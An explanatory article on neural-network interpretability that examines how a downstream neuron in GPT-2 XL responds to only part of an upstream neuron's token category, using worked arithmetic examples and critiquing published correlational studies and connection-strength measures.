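# How a downstream neuron picks out part of an upstream neuron's category

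## What a neuron's category is and how neurons connect

Artificial neural networks consist of layers of computing units called neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation, which is high for some of the network's inputs and low or zero for the rest. A neuron in a language model may have a high activation on legal words, and a neuron in an image classifier may have one on pictures of dogs. Neurons in later layers compute their activations from the outputs of earlier layers, and a later neuron often responds to only part of what an earlier one responds to. Researchers who study the inside of trained networks want to know what picks out that part and how to tell which part it is.

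In *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) describe a case in GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. A neuron in its first layer responds most strongly to legal vocabulary, such as "patent", "lawsuit", "plaintiff" and "allegation". This neuron has a strong positive connection to a neuron in the second layer. From that vocabulary, the second-layer neuron responds strongly to "charges", "claims", "accusations", "allegations", "alleging" and similar words. In such a pair, the earlier neuron is called the upstream neuron and the later one the downstream neuron.

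The case is puzzling because the upstream neuron passes on only one number per word. An activation of 3 has about the same effect on the downstream neuron whichever legal word produced it. So the connection alone cannot distinguish allegations from other legal words that activate the upstream neuron just as much.

### The arithmetic of one neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and adds one more constant, the bias. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the result is

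z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

This z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed activation function f and outputs f(z). Training sets the weights and the bias, which then stay the same for every input.

ReLU, the simplest common activation function, keeps a positive z as it is and turns a negative z into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5 has a pre-activation of 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the inputs 1 and 0.5, so its activation is 1. On the inputs 0.2 and 1, its pre-activation is 0.4 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.1, so its activation is 0. GPT-2 XL uses a smoother function, GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. The result is nearly z for a large positive z, nearly zero for a large negative z, and slightly below zero for a moderately negative z.

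When a neuron's inputs are the activations of upstream neurons, its weights show how it connects to them. A higher upstream activation raises the downstream pre-activation if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) found that people can sometimes make sense of these weights by eye. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to curves in one orientation. Its strong positive weights come from simpler curve neurons with similar orientations and lie along the curve. Its weights from simpler neurons for the opposite orientation are negative.

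### Tokens and embeddings

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 of them, including whole words such as "lawsuit" and fragments such as "reverber". For each token, the model stores a list of numbers learned in training, called an embedding. In GPT-2 XL an embedding has 1,600 numbers, so one can picture each token as an arrow in 1,600-dimensional space.

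Tokens with related meanings or uses tend to have arrows that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v, it is their dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The value is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

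A cosine similarity means little without something to compare it with, because the same tokens can score very differently with different embeddings. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) measured groups of tokens that strongly activate the same GPT-2 XL neuron. Their average similarity was about 0.40 with GPT-2 XL's own embeddings and 0.89 with those of BERT, another language model. Cosine similarity also reflects more than meaning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, cites an earlier finding that word frequency heavily influences the geometry of word embeddings.

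### How neurons connect inside GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. In each of its 48 layers, an attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, so the model's computation at one word can depend on earlier words. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately. The neurons discussed here are in the MLP layers, with 6,400 in each and 307,200 in all. Layers are numbered from zero, so the first two MLP layers are layer 0 and layer 1.

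What holds the layers together is the residual stream. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector of 1,600 numbers, which starts out as the token's embedding plus a vector that encodes the position. Every sublayer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. For an MLP layer that happens in three steps:

1. The model rescales the current vector, and each of the 6,400 neurons computes its own weighted sum of the 1,600 numbers and adds its bias.
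2. Each neuron applies GELU to get its activation.
3. Each neuron has a second list of 1,600 weights for its output. The model multiplies that list by the neuron's activation and adds the product to the stream.

A neuron in layer 0 affects a neuron in layer 1 through the residual stream, not through a single stored weight. The upstream neuron adds a vector to the stream, and the downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's contents, which include the output of all 6,400 upstream neurons, the token's embedding, and the output of two attention sublayers. One can still calculate from the weights how strongly one neuron affects another. OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), a release of code and data on GPT-2 XL, lists these strengths for the most strongly connected pairs.

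### The category and its label

Logicians and psychologists describe a category by its extension, the set of its members, and its intension, the set of properties that make something a member (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024, *Neuropsychology of AI*). For a neuron, only the extension can be measured directly, by running many texts through the model and recording which tokens produce high activations. A neuron's category is the set of inputs that activate it strongly, together with whatever property they share.

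A token can belong to a neuron's category to a greater or lesser degree, because activation varies in degree. *The Process of Categorical Clipping* borrows from fuzzy set theory, in which an element can belong to a set partially. In the widest sense, the category's extension includes every token with a membership above zero, while in a narrower sense it includes only tokens at or above some high cutoff. Pichat and colleagues distinguish both from the interpretation, which is a meaning that someone infers from the set.

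Most people see the interpretation first, because it comes as a short label. In the opening case, the upstream neuron is labeled "legal concepts" and the downstream neuron is labeled "unverified assertions". The downstream label is broader than "allegations" because that neuron also responds strongly to "rumor" and "notorious", which are not especially legal words. Its category therefore lies only partly inside the upstream category.

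Labels can be quite wrong about the sets they describe. The largest collection of labels for GPT-2 XL comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which Steven Bills and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-4 wrote each label after seeing pieces of text with the neuron's activations. It then used the label to predict activations, and the label's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. Of the 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a label that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) interpreted labels more strictly, taking each to mean that the neuron activates on all text that refers to a concept and on no other text. Under this reading, even the labels in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates.

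A neuron's label can be wrong. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) used one neuron's weights to find the token embeddings that fit it best. These included "Nevertheless" and "Storage", neither of which is a verb, although the neuron's public label was "verbs related to maintaining or keeping something". So if a downstream neuron's label seems narrower than an upstream neuron's, that is weak evidence that the downstream neuron has selected part of the upstream category. Whether it has depends on how the categories themselves overlap.

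### What a list of 100 tokens leaves out

Pichat and colleagues represent each neuron by its core tokens, the 100 tokens with the highest average activation in that neuron. They deliberately chose a fairly long list because GPT-4 had written its labels from only the five text passages with the highest activations, which they argued show just a small part of what a neuron responds to. A list of 100 shows more, and it makes any two neurons easy to compare by counting the tokens they share.

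The list still covers only about 0.2% of GPT-2's vocabulary. It leaves out tokens that activate the neuron moderately, although OpenAI's data also include random samples from several levels of activation, which would show some of them. Every neuron also gets a list of 100 tokens, however broad or narrow its category is. Some GPT-2 neurons respond to very specific tokens, such as "the", so most of the tokens on their lists will hardly activate them.

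The cutoff at 100 tokens is also somewhat arbitrary. On average, about 47 of a neuron's 100 core tokens in layer 0, and about 35 in layer 1, have the same activation, to two decimal places, as a neighbor in the ranking. Tiny differences can therefore determine which token comes 100th and which comes 101st, and the released activations contain small errors. OpenAI reported in August 2023 that it had run the models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original. The median error was 0.009 in GPT-2 small, a smaller model of the same family.

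The biggest loss is probably context, because averaging a token's activation over all the texts in which it occurs hides the differences between its uses. Pichat and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Some neurons' categories are defined by context. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) lists several kinds that the OpenAI project found, including neurons that respond when a token repeats and neurons that respond when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in 1, 2, 3, 5. Almost any token can break a pattern, so no list of tokens could express that category.

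### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond strongly to several apparently unrelated kinds of input. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) show one in a ResNet, a type of image classifier. The image patches that activate this neuron most show either hairy dogs or mazes. Their method separates the two groups by which upstream neurons drive each. Lists of top inputs can understate such mixtures, because a dominant kind of input may crowd a weaker one off the list.

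*The Process of Categorical Clipping* describes a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL that is probably polysemantic, though the paper does not use that word. The neuron's core tokens include "ID", "pid", "IDA", "mom", "phone", "CAR", "but" and "Ratio". The first three share some letters but have no obvious connection to "mom".

It is also hard to be sure that the inputs a neuron responds to have nothing in common. OpenAI points out that a neuron with a baffling set of inputs might represent many concepts, or a single one that people have no word for. In image models, researchers can check by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Olah and colleagues did this for an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle feature common to cats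 and cars.

Polysemantic neurons make connections much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the result is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider one at a time. They think such neurons arise from superposition, in which a network spreads its features over shared neurons to fit in more of them. Because an upstream neuron can mix unrelated kinds, a downstream neuron may select part of its category in two ways. It may respond to a narrower group within one theme, such as allegations within legal vocabulary, or to one of several unrelated kinds, such as dogs but not mazes.

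### Where the question came from

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles published by OpenAI researchers between March 2020 and April 2021. The researchers tried to explain neurons in image models through the weights that connect them to earlier neurons, and in 2021 this line of research turned to language models. Pichat and colleagues, a group at Neocognition with ties to several French universities, began publishing on GPT-2 XL neurons in 2024. That December, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Artificial Intelligences Think?*, proposed three factors in the weighted sum that shape a downstream neuron's category. The group's 2025 papers called the selection of part of an upstream neuron's category "categorical clipping", and Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, built on this idea to propose an explanation of polysemantic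 neurons other than superposition. The group describes its method as statistical analysis of activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the strictest sense of "mechanistic" to the idea of a causal mechanism, and in that sense correlations between inputs and activations are not enough to explain how a network works.

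## How a weighted sum selects part of an upstream category

If two tokens, s and t, activate an upstream neuron A equally, A contributes the same amount to the downstream sum for both. That amount cancels when one subtracts t's pre-activation from s's:

z(s) − z(t) = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ(s) − xᵢ(t)), summed over every input except A

The bias also cancels, because it is constant, so any downstream difference between s and t must come from the other inputs. The bias and the activation function determine whether that difference matters, because they set how large the weighted sum must be to produce a high activation.

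In GPT-2 XL, those other inputs are everything else in the residual stream. The model also rescales the stream by a factor that varies from token to token, so equal activations of A make only roughly equal contributions. But that factor depends on the whole stream, so it is hardly a property of the connection from A.

A single connection can distinguish two tokens only by how strongly they activate A. If nothing else varied, a positive weight would make the downstream neuron respond to tokens that activate A above some cutoff, and a negative weight would make it respond to those below one. The connection could therefore pick out the 20 legal words that activate A most, but not the allegation words if their activations are scattered among those of other legal words.

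Pichat and colleagues make a similar argument in *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring*. Two tokens can activate one upstream neuron about equally while only one of the tokens also activates a second upstream neuron. That token has the larger weighted sum, so only that token enters the downstream category.

### Weapons and kitchen tools

In an example from Pichat and colleagues, one upstream neuron responds to weapons, and its core tokens include "knife", "gun", "mortar", "bomb" and "cleaver". Another responds to kitchen tools, including "knife", "spatula", "mixer", "mortar" and "cleaver". A downstream neuron can pick out the subset that the two lists share, which is "knife", "mortar" and "cleaver".

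The table shows the calculation for four of these tokens, using invented numbers. Neuron A responds to weapons and neuron B to kitchen tools. The downstream neuron has a weight of 1 for each, a bias of −5 and a ReLU.

| Token | Activation of A | Activation of B | Weighted sum | After the bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| cleaver | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| gun | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
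| spatula | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Only "knife" and "cleaver" pass the ReLU. "Gun" does not, even though it is A's strongest token and activates A twice as much as "cleaver" does. With GPT-2 XL's GELU instead of the ReLU, the outputs would be about 0.84 for these two tokens and −0.16 for the others, so the selection would be the same.

The bias determines which tokens the downstream neuron selects. With a bias of −3, all four tokens pass, so the downstream category covers both weapons and kitchen tools. With a bias between −4 and −6, only the tokens common to both categories pass. At −6 or below, none of the four pass.

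One can also picture each token as a point on a graph, with A's activation on one axis and B's on the other. The weights and bias define a straight line, and the tokens on one side of it pass. This limits what one neuron can select. For instance, no weights and bias can pass "gun" and "spatula" but block both "knife" and a word such as "Tuesday", which activates neither A nor B. Blocking "Tuesday" requires a bias of zero or below. The two weights must then add up to more than half the size of the bias for "gun" and "spatula" to pass, but to no more than a third of it for "knife" to fail. Selecting the tokens that belong to exactly one of the two categories would take another input or layer.

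### Excluding tokens with a negative weight

If B's weight changes sign to −1 and the bias is set to zero, "gun" still gets 4 from A and nothing from B, so its output is 4. "Knife" gets 3 − 3 = 0, "cleaver" gets 2 − 4 = −2 and "spatula" gets −4, so all three have an output of zero. The downstream neuron now responds to a different part of A's category, weapons that are not kitchen tools. Lowering a neuron's input through a negative weight is called inhibition.

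The curve neurons in InceptionV1 are a real example, with negative weights from neurons for the opposite orientation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in a language model. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, which leaves few enough connections to trace by hand. One of these models has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In its first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for both single and double quotes, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and the second's to predict the matching one.

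Both neurons take their input from the embeddings of the quote tokens, rather than one from the other, but the arithmetic is the same. The evidence is stronger than a match between lists of tokens because Gao and colleagues intervened on the model. When they froze everything outside the relevant circuit at its average activation, the models still performed well on their tasks. When they removed the circuit and left the rest, performance fell severely.

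It is much harder to say what one connection contributes in an ordinary model than in a weight-sparse one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing the affected contexts, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of the sparse models of Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. GPT-2 XL is also an ordinary model, so most of its selections probably depend on many weights at once.

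### Priming, attention and phasing

The three factors that Pichat and colleagues proposed each correspond to one part of the formula, and their names come from psychology:

- Priming is the effect of the upstream activation x. The more strongly a token activates an upstream neuron, the more it tends to activate downstream neurons with a strong connection to it.
- Attention is the effect of the connection weight w. A larger weight gives an upstream neuron more influence on the downstream category. This has nothing to do with the attention heads of a transformer.
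- Phasing is the effect of the sum Σ. A token that strongly activates several upstream neurons at once gets a contribution from each.

In the first version of the example, "gun" had a pre-activation of 4 − 5 = −1, and each factor could raise it above zero. With priming, "gun" would activate A at 6 instead of 4, giving 6 − 5 = 1. With attention, A's weight would be 2 instead of 1, giving 8 − 5 = 3. With phasing, "gun" would also activate B at 2, giving 4 + 2 − 5 = 1.

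The formula multiplies weight by activation, so the effect of each depends on the other. Doubling A's weight, for example, does nothing for "spatula", which does not activate A. Phasing means that several contributions are large at the same time; it is not a separate quantity in the formula.

In *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*, Pichat and colleagues also state that priming and attention cannot select a subset without phasing. The weighted sum does not require phasing, since a large enough activation or weight can select "gun" on its own. The claim may still hold for most selections in GPT-2 XL if a single upstream neuron rarely contributes enough to overcome the bias and the other inputs, which would have to be measured.

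### Overlapping and complementary subsets

The subsets of tokens that a downstream neuron takes from its upstream neurons can overlap, when the same tokens come from several upstream neurons, or complement one another, when each upstream neuron supplies different tokens. Pichat and colleagues associate overlap with phasing and complementation with attention.

In the legal example, the subsets for downstream neuron 121 in layer 1 overlap. Pichat and colleagues compare three of its strongest upstream neurons, labeled "legal concepts", "document elements" and "linguistic elements". "Claim" and "allegedly" are core tokens of neuron 121 and all three upstream neurons. "Purported", "reportedly", "alleges" and "alleged" each come from two of the three.

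This suggests that the downstream neuron responds to allegations rather than to legal vocabulary in general because allegation words get support from more than one upstream neuron. However, the comparison covers only tokens that entered the downstream category. Confirming the explanation would also require checking that words such as "patent" and "plaintiff" lack this support, or that something else suppresses them.

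Neuron 1 in the same layer has complementary subsets. Its label is "cultural & social contexts", and its tokens come from three quite different places:

| Label of the upstream neuron | Some of the tokens it shares with neuron 1 |
|---|---|
| Cultural geography | "Argentine", "Luis", "Juan", "Puerto" |
| Categorical data | "transfer", "incub", "stint" |
| Sports entity names | "goalkeeper", "relegation", "Cardiff", "Southampton" |

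Complementary tokens are sometimes close in meaning. In other examples from Pichat and colleagues, one upstream neuron supplies "manager" while another supplies "Wenger", "Klopp" and "Mourinho", the names of football managers. Some pairs are opposites, such as "love" and "hate", and others only share letters, such as "Said" and "id". The researchers could see no link between one pair, "manager" and "ID". A downstream neuron that gathers tokens like these can easily become polysemantic.

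Both patterns can occur in one neuron. In the weapons example with a bias of −3, "knife" and "cleaver" produce an output of 3 because both upstream neurons contribute. "Gun" and "spatula" produce an output of only 1 because just one upstream neuron contributes to each. The tokens with the highest activations therefore belong to both categories, while the weaker ones are a mixture of tokens from one category or the other. Pichat and colleagues suggest that this is why a neuron's strongest tokens tend to resemble one another more than its moderately strong ones do.

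### The test on GPT-2 XL

To test the three factors, Pichat and colleagues took all 6,400 neurons in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, along with each neuron's 100 core tokens and the 10 layer-0 neurons with the highest connection strengths to it in OpenAI's data. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between several pairs of quantities. This measure compares only the order of values. It is 1 if two quantities always rise together, 0 if their orders have no overall relation, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

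| Factor | First quantity | Second quantity | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priming | Average activation rank of core tokens in the downstream neurons, from 1 to 100 | Average of the tokens' summed activations in the 10 upstream neurons | .94 |
| Attention | The same average activation rank | Average summed connection strength to those upstream neurons that have the token among their own core tokens | .999 |
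| Attention | Average rank of an upstream neuron's connection strength | Average number of core tokens it shares with the downstream neuron | .989 |
| Phasing | Activation of a core token in the downstream neuron | Number of the 10 upstream neurons that also have it as a core token | .976 (mean over single neurons); .989 (all data together) |

For priming and the first attention result, the researchers used only core tokens that activate at least one of the 10 upstream neurons. The phasing correlation was positive in 99.45% of the downstream neurons.

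The .999 for attention is hard to separate from phasing, which the paper measures by the number of upstream neurons that share a token. A token on the lists of three upstream neurons gets the sum of three connection strengths, while a token on one list gets only one, so the summed strength rises with the number of neurons that share the token. It would still rise if all 10 connections had the same weight.

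The second attention result, .989, avoids this problem because it is measured one upstream neuron at a time. It shows that, on average, the more strongly connected of the 10 upstream neurons share more core tokens with the downstream neuron.

The test also leaves out inhibition. It covers only the 10 upstream neurons with the highest positive connection strengths, although OpenAI's data also list the most negative connections. If a negative connection keeps "patent" out of neuron 121's category, these correlations would not show it.

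### Why the correlations are so high

Most of the correlations of .94 to .999 describe averages over thousands of neurons. Averaging removes nearly all of the variation between tokens, so these correlations are less remarkable than they would be for single tokens.

An invented example shows how much averaging can raise a correlation. Suppose the summed upstream activation rises on average from 10 for the lowest-ranked core token to 11 for the highest, while single tokens scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 3. Across single tokens, the correlation between rank and upstream activation is then only about .10, so a token's upstream activation is a poor predictor of its rank. Averaging the tokens at each rank over 6,400 neurons shrinks the scatter by a factor of √6,400 = 80, to about 0.04, if the neurons vary independently. The correlation between the 100 ranks and their averages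 is then about .99.

Statisticians call a correlation between group averages an ecological correlation, and psychologists have met the same problem in their own data. *More Voodoo Correlations* (2012, *The Journal of General Psychology*) discusses how measures based on averages inflate correlations. The average trend can still be real. In the invented case, upstream activation does rise with rank, and the high correlation shows that the rise is steady, not that it is large compared with the differences between tokens. The single-neuron plots in Pichat and colleagues fit this reading, since their example neurons for priming and attention have a positive but less pronounced trend.

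The phasing result of .976 probably rests on averages too, even though it is a mean of correlations within single neurons. The number of upstream neurons that share a token can take only eleven values, from 0 to 10. Pichat and colleagues found that a downstream neuron usually shares fewer than six core tokens with each of these upstream neurons, so many of its 100 core tokens must have a count of zero. Tied counts limit how high the correlation can go. If 60 of the 100 tokens have the same count, ρ can reach only about .89 across single tokens, even if the rest are perfectly ordered. A mean of .976 is easier to explain if the researchers first averaged the activations of tokens with the same count, which would leave only a few points per neuron.

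### How much the formula guarantees

Part of the result follows from the arithmetic. If all other inputs stay the same, a positive weight must produce the priming trend, and several positive contributions must add up to more than any one of them alone. Negative average trends would most likely have meant that other inputs were counteracting these connections.

The formula does not guarantee that 10 of the 6,400 upstream neurons matter much, or that they outweigh the embedding and the attention sublayers, so a trend with so few of the inputs is informative. But the trend could also arise because neurons in layers 0 and 1 both read the token's embedding from the residual stream. Two neurons with similar input weights will respond to many of the same tokens even if the connection between them contributes nothing. A comparison with weakly connected upstream neurons would help to separate these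 explanations, and changing the upstream activations would do so more directly.

The test also cannot rank the three factors by importance. Pichat and colleagues used all three in one regression to predict activation rank, and found that phasing accounts for .74 of the variance, attention for .75 and priming for .54. These shares add up to 2.03, but the shares of unrelated factors could not exceed 1 in total. The three measures therefore overlap heavily, partly because all of them increase when more upstream neurons share a token. The researchers suspected this overlap, and also found that the regression's errors did not meet its statistical assumptions. They describe its results as only illustrative.

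These correlations are also limited because they include only tokens that are already core tokens of the downstream neuron. They therefore concern the order of tokens within the downstream category, whereas selection determines which upstream tokens enter it. In the weapons example, this would mean studying "knife" and "cleaver" but not "gun". A test of selection would start from all 100 core tokens of an upstream neuron and check whether the three factors predict which of them the downstream neuron retains.

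## Measuring the connection between two neurons in a transformer

Pichat and colleagues treat OpenAI's connection strengths as the weights in the downstream neuron's sum, as if each MLP layer fed directly into the next. The neurons actually connect through the residual stream, so the strength of a connection depends on how well the vector the upstream neuron adds to the stream matches the direction the downstream neuron responds to.

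Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call a neuron's input weights its reader and its output weights its writer. They trained several transformers and examined every MLP neuron in the largest, a 405-million-parameter model. Only about one neuron in twelve had a sizable direct effect on next-token prediction. Most acted through the readers of later layers, so much of what neurons do depends on the connections between them.

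### The connection-strength formula

Before an MLP layer reads the stream, the model normalizes the vector. It subtracts the average of the 1,600 numbers, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each number by a learned constant called the gain, and adds another learned constant. The gains stay the same for every input, while σ changes with the token and its context.

Suppose the upstream neuron has output weights o and activation a, so it adds a × o to the stream. If the downstream layer has gains g and the downstream neuron has input weights r, the upstream neuron adds this much to the downstream pre-activation:

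contribution = (a / σ) × C, where C = o₁g₁r₁ + o₂g₂r₂ + … + o₁₆₀₀g₁₆₀₀r₁₆₀₀

C is the connection strength in OpenAI's data. Here is the calculation for a stream of only three numbers, with invented weights:

| Place in the vector | Output weight o | Gain g | Input weight r | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

The products add up to C = 3.5. With an upstream activation of 2 and a σ of 5, the contribution is 2 × 3.5 / 5 = 1.4. A different downstream neuron in the same layer, with input weights 1, 0.5 and 2, has C = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the contribution to it along this path is zero however high the upstream activation is.

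The formula ignores the step in which the model subtracts the average. The output weights in the table average zero, so ignoring it makes no difference there. But if they were 3, 0 and 0, the formula would give 4.5, while the model would first subtract 1 from each and get 3.5. The error is small for neurons whose output weights average close to zero.

### What the formula leaves out

The connection strength also leaves out σ. In the example, if the token's σ were 2.5 instead of 5, the same activation would contribute 2.8, twice as much. At any one token, σ divides every contribution equally, so it does not change which upstream neuron contributes most. But it does affect comparisons between tokens, which a study of selection makes.

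Oh and colleagues corrected for this when they compared each neuron's input weights with its own output weights. They replaced the input weights with the average effect of a small change in the stream on the neuron's activation, which accounts for both the normalization and the slope of the activation function. In their small and medium GELU models, the raw weights gave the same sign as the corrected measure for 96–99% of neurons. The raw weights therefore probably give the right sign for most connections between neurons too, but this is little evidence about the size of those connections. The two measures disagreed in the first layers of OLMo-1B, whose neurons have a more complicated activation function.

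C also covers only the direct path, which links two neurons at the same position in the text. In GPT-2 XL, the attention sublayer of layer 1 reads the stream after the layer-0 neurons have written to it and before the layer-1 neurons read it, so it can carry an upstream neuron's output to later positions. A neuron that responds to "lawsuit" may therefore affect a layer-1 neuron several words later. When the two neurons' layers are further apart, indirect paths also run through the MLP layers between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can influence any later one because every component adds its output to the same stream. The strength of a path through attention depends on which positions the attention heads attend to in a given text, so no single number can describe it.

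Other components can also cancel what a neuron writes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that MLP outputs tended to point against those of earlier MLP and attention sublayers, and attention outputs against those of earlier MLPs. The attention sublayer between GPT-2 XL's first two MLP layers could therefore remove part of an upstream neuron's contribution before the downstream neuron reads it. In the models Oh and colleagues tested, a neuron's contribution was about three fifths of what the direct path predicts after four layers, and about one fifth after twelve. The loss is probably smaller between adjacent layers.

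Finally, C does not depend on how active the upstream neuron is. A neuron with a connection strength of 3.5 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes less than one with a strength of 1 and a typical activation of 4. Pichat and colleagues studied the 10 upstream neurons with the highest connection strengths, which are therefore not necessarily the 10 that contribute most.

### Why some large connections do nothing

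GPT-2 XL has about 41 million pairs of a layer-0 and a layer-1 neuron. Each upstream neuron has 1,600 output weights and each downstream neuron has 1,600 input weights, so apart from the gains, all the connection strengths come from about 20 million weights. Training therefore cannot set every connection separately. A change that strengthens a useful connection also changes many others, some of which can become large without being useful.

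Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such side effects interference weights in their informal note *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They trained a small network to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then recover them. The only useful connections run from each feature to itself, but the trained network also had many connections between different features. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, while the others were unrelated across the two. In a more complicated version, useful and useless connections overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

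The same thing happens in a trained language model. In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP layer's neurons with learned features, which are units found by training a second model to imitate the layer. They calculated the roughly 331 million connections among tokens, text positions, features and outputs, and estimated how much each one changes the model's predictions.

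For example, the token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to the output "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Other inputs nearly always outweigh this connection. It affected predictions about a thousandth as much as the most effective connections from "IN" did, and it made them worse.

Many of the other connections also did very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only about 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3 at the end of training. Removing the smallest connections instead raised the loss more at every level of pruning. Still, size sometimes did indicate how helpful a connection was, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest connections were also among the most helpful.

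It is unclear how far such results carry over to neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) paired learned features in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, with neurons that have similar output weights. For each pair, it measured how often the neuron's activation is higher on a token that activates the feature than on one that does not. The median was 97.7% (chance is 50%), but 29% of the pairs scored below 70%. So some features behave much like single neurons, but similar output weights don't guarantee this.

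### Correcting for joint activity

A positive connection has no effect on real inputs if the downstream neuron stays inactive whenever the upstream neuron is active. This happens when the other terms in the downstream neuron's sum keep it below its threshold despite the upstream neuron's contribution. Measuring how active the two neurons are together can correct for this.

Anthropic researchers proposed such a correction in 2025, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

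TWERA = C × average of (upstream activation × downstream activation) / average downstream activation

TWERA multiplies the connection strength by the average upstream activation, weighting each token by how strongly it activates the downstream neuron. Suppose a downstream neuron has an activation of 2 on "claims", 1 on "allegations" and 0 on "patent" and "plaintiff". One upstream neuron has a connection strength of 5 but is active only on "patent" and "plaintiff", so its TWERA is 0. Another has a connection strength of 1 but an activation of 3 on both "claims" and "allegations", so its TWERA is 1 × (3 × 2 + 3 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 3.

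*Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the corrected weights, TWERA, can differ significantly from the raw weights. They also depend on the texts used to measure joint activity, so a connection that looks unimportant in news articles might matter in legal documents. Turner and colleagues therefore scored connections by their estimated effect on the model's output, but found the results quite similar to TWERA.

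A more serious problem for studying selection is that TWERA misses inhibition. Suppose a third neuron is active on "patent" and has a strong negative connection to the downstream neuron that keeps it from responding to that word. These two neurons are never active together, so their TWERA is zero, even though this connection is why the downstream neuron responds to only part of the legal vocabulary.

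The activations of GELU neurons can fall to about −0.17, so a neuron that is inactive on most tokens can have an average activation near or below zero. Dividing by that average gives unstable or misleading results. The learned features that TWERA was designed for do not have this problem, because their activations are never negative. For GPT-2 XL, one could count only activations above some positive cutoff.

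### Shared tokens without a connection

Even correcting for joint activity cannot show that one neuron causes another's response. As with the correlations in GPT-2 XL, both neurons may be responding to a common cause, the token's embedding.

The downstream pre-activation shows where this enters. Apart from constants, it is

z = (E + H + a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + a₆₄₀₀C₆₄₀₀) / σ

E is what the token's embedding contributes directly, H is what the attention sublayers and the position vector contribute, and the remaining terms come from the 6,400 upstream neurons.

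The downstream neuron from the table can illustrate the problem. Multiplying its input weights by the gains gives 1.5, −1 and 0.5. Suppose an upstream neuron reads the stream with weights 1, −1 and 0, and the embeddings are (3, −2, −1) for "allegation" and (−2, 1, 1) for "Tuesday". Before the division by σ, the embeddings contribute:

| Token | To the upstream neuron | To the downstream neuron |
|---|---|---|
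| allegation | 5 | 6 |
| Tuesday | −3 | −3.5 |

Both neurons therefore favor "allegation". But if the upstream neuron's output weights are 3, 2 and −5, the strength of their connection is 4.5 − 2 − 2.5 = 0, so they have no direct connection.

In GPT-2 XL, the neuron pairs that Pichat and colleagues studied have strong connections, and more strongly connected upstream neurons shared more core tokens with their downstream neurons on average. A common cause would produce that trend only if more strongly connected neurons also had more similar input weights. This could happen if upstream neurons' output weights resembled their own input weights, because downstream input weights that matched those output weights would then match the upstream input weights too.

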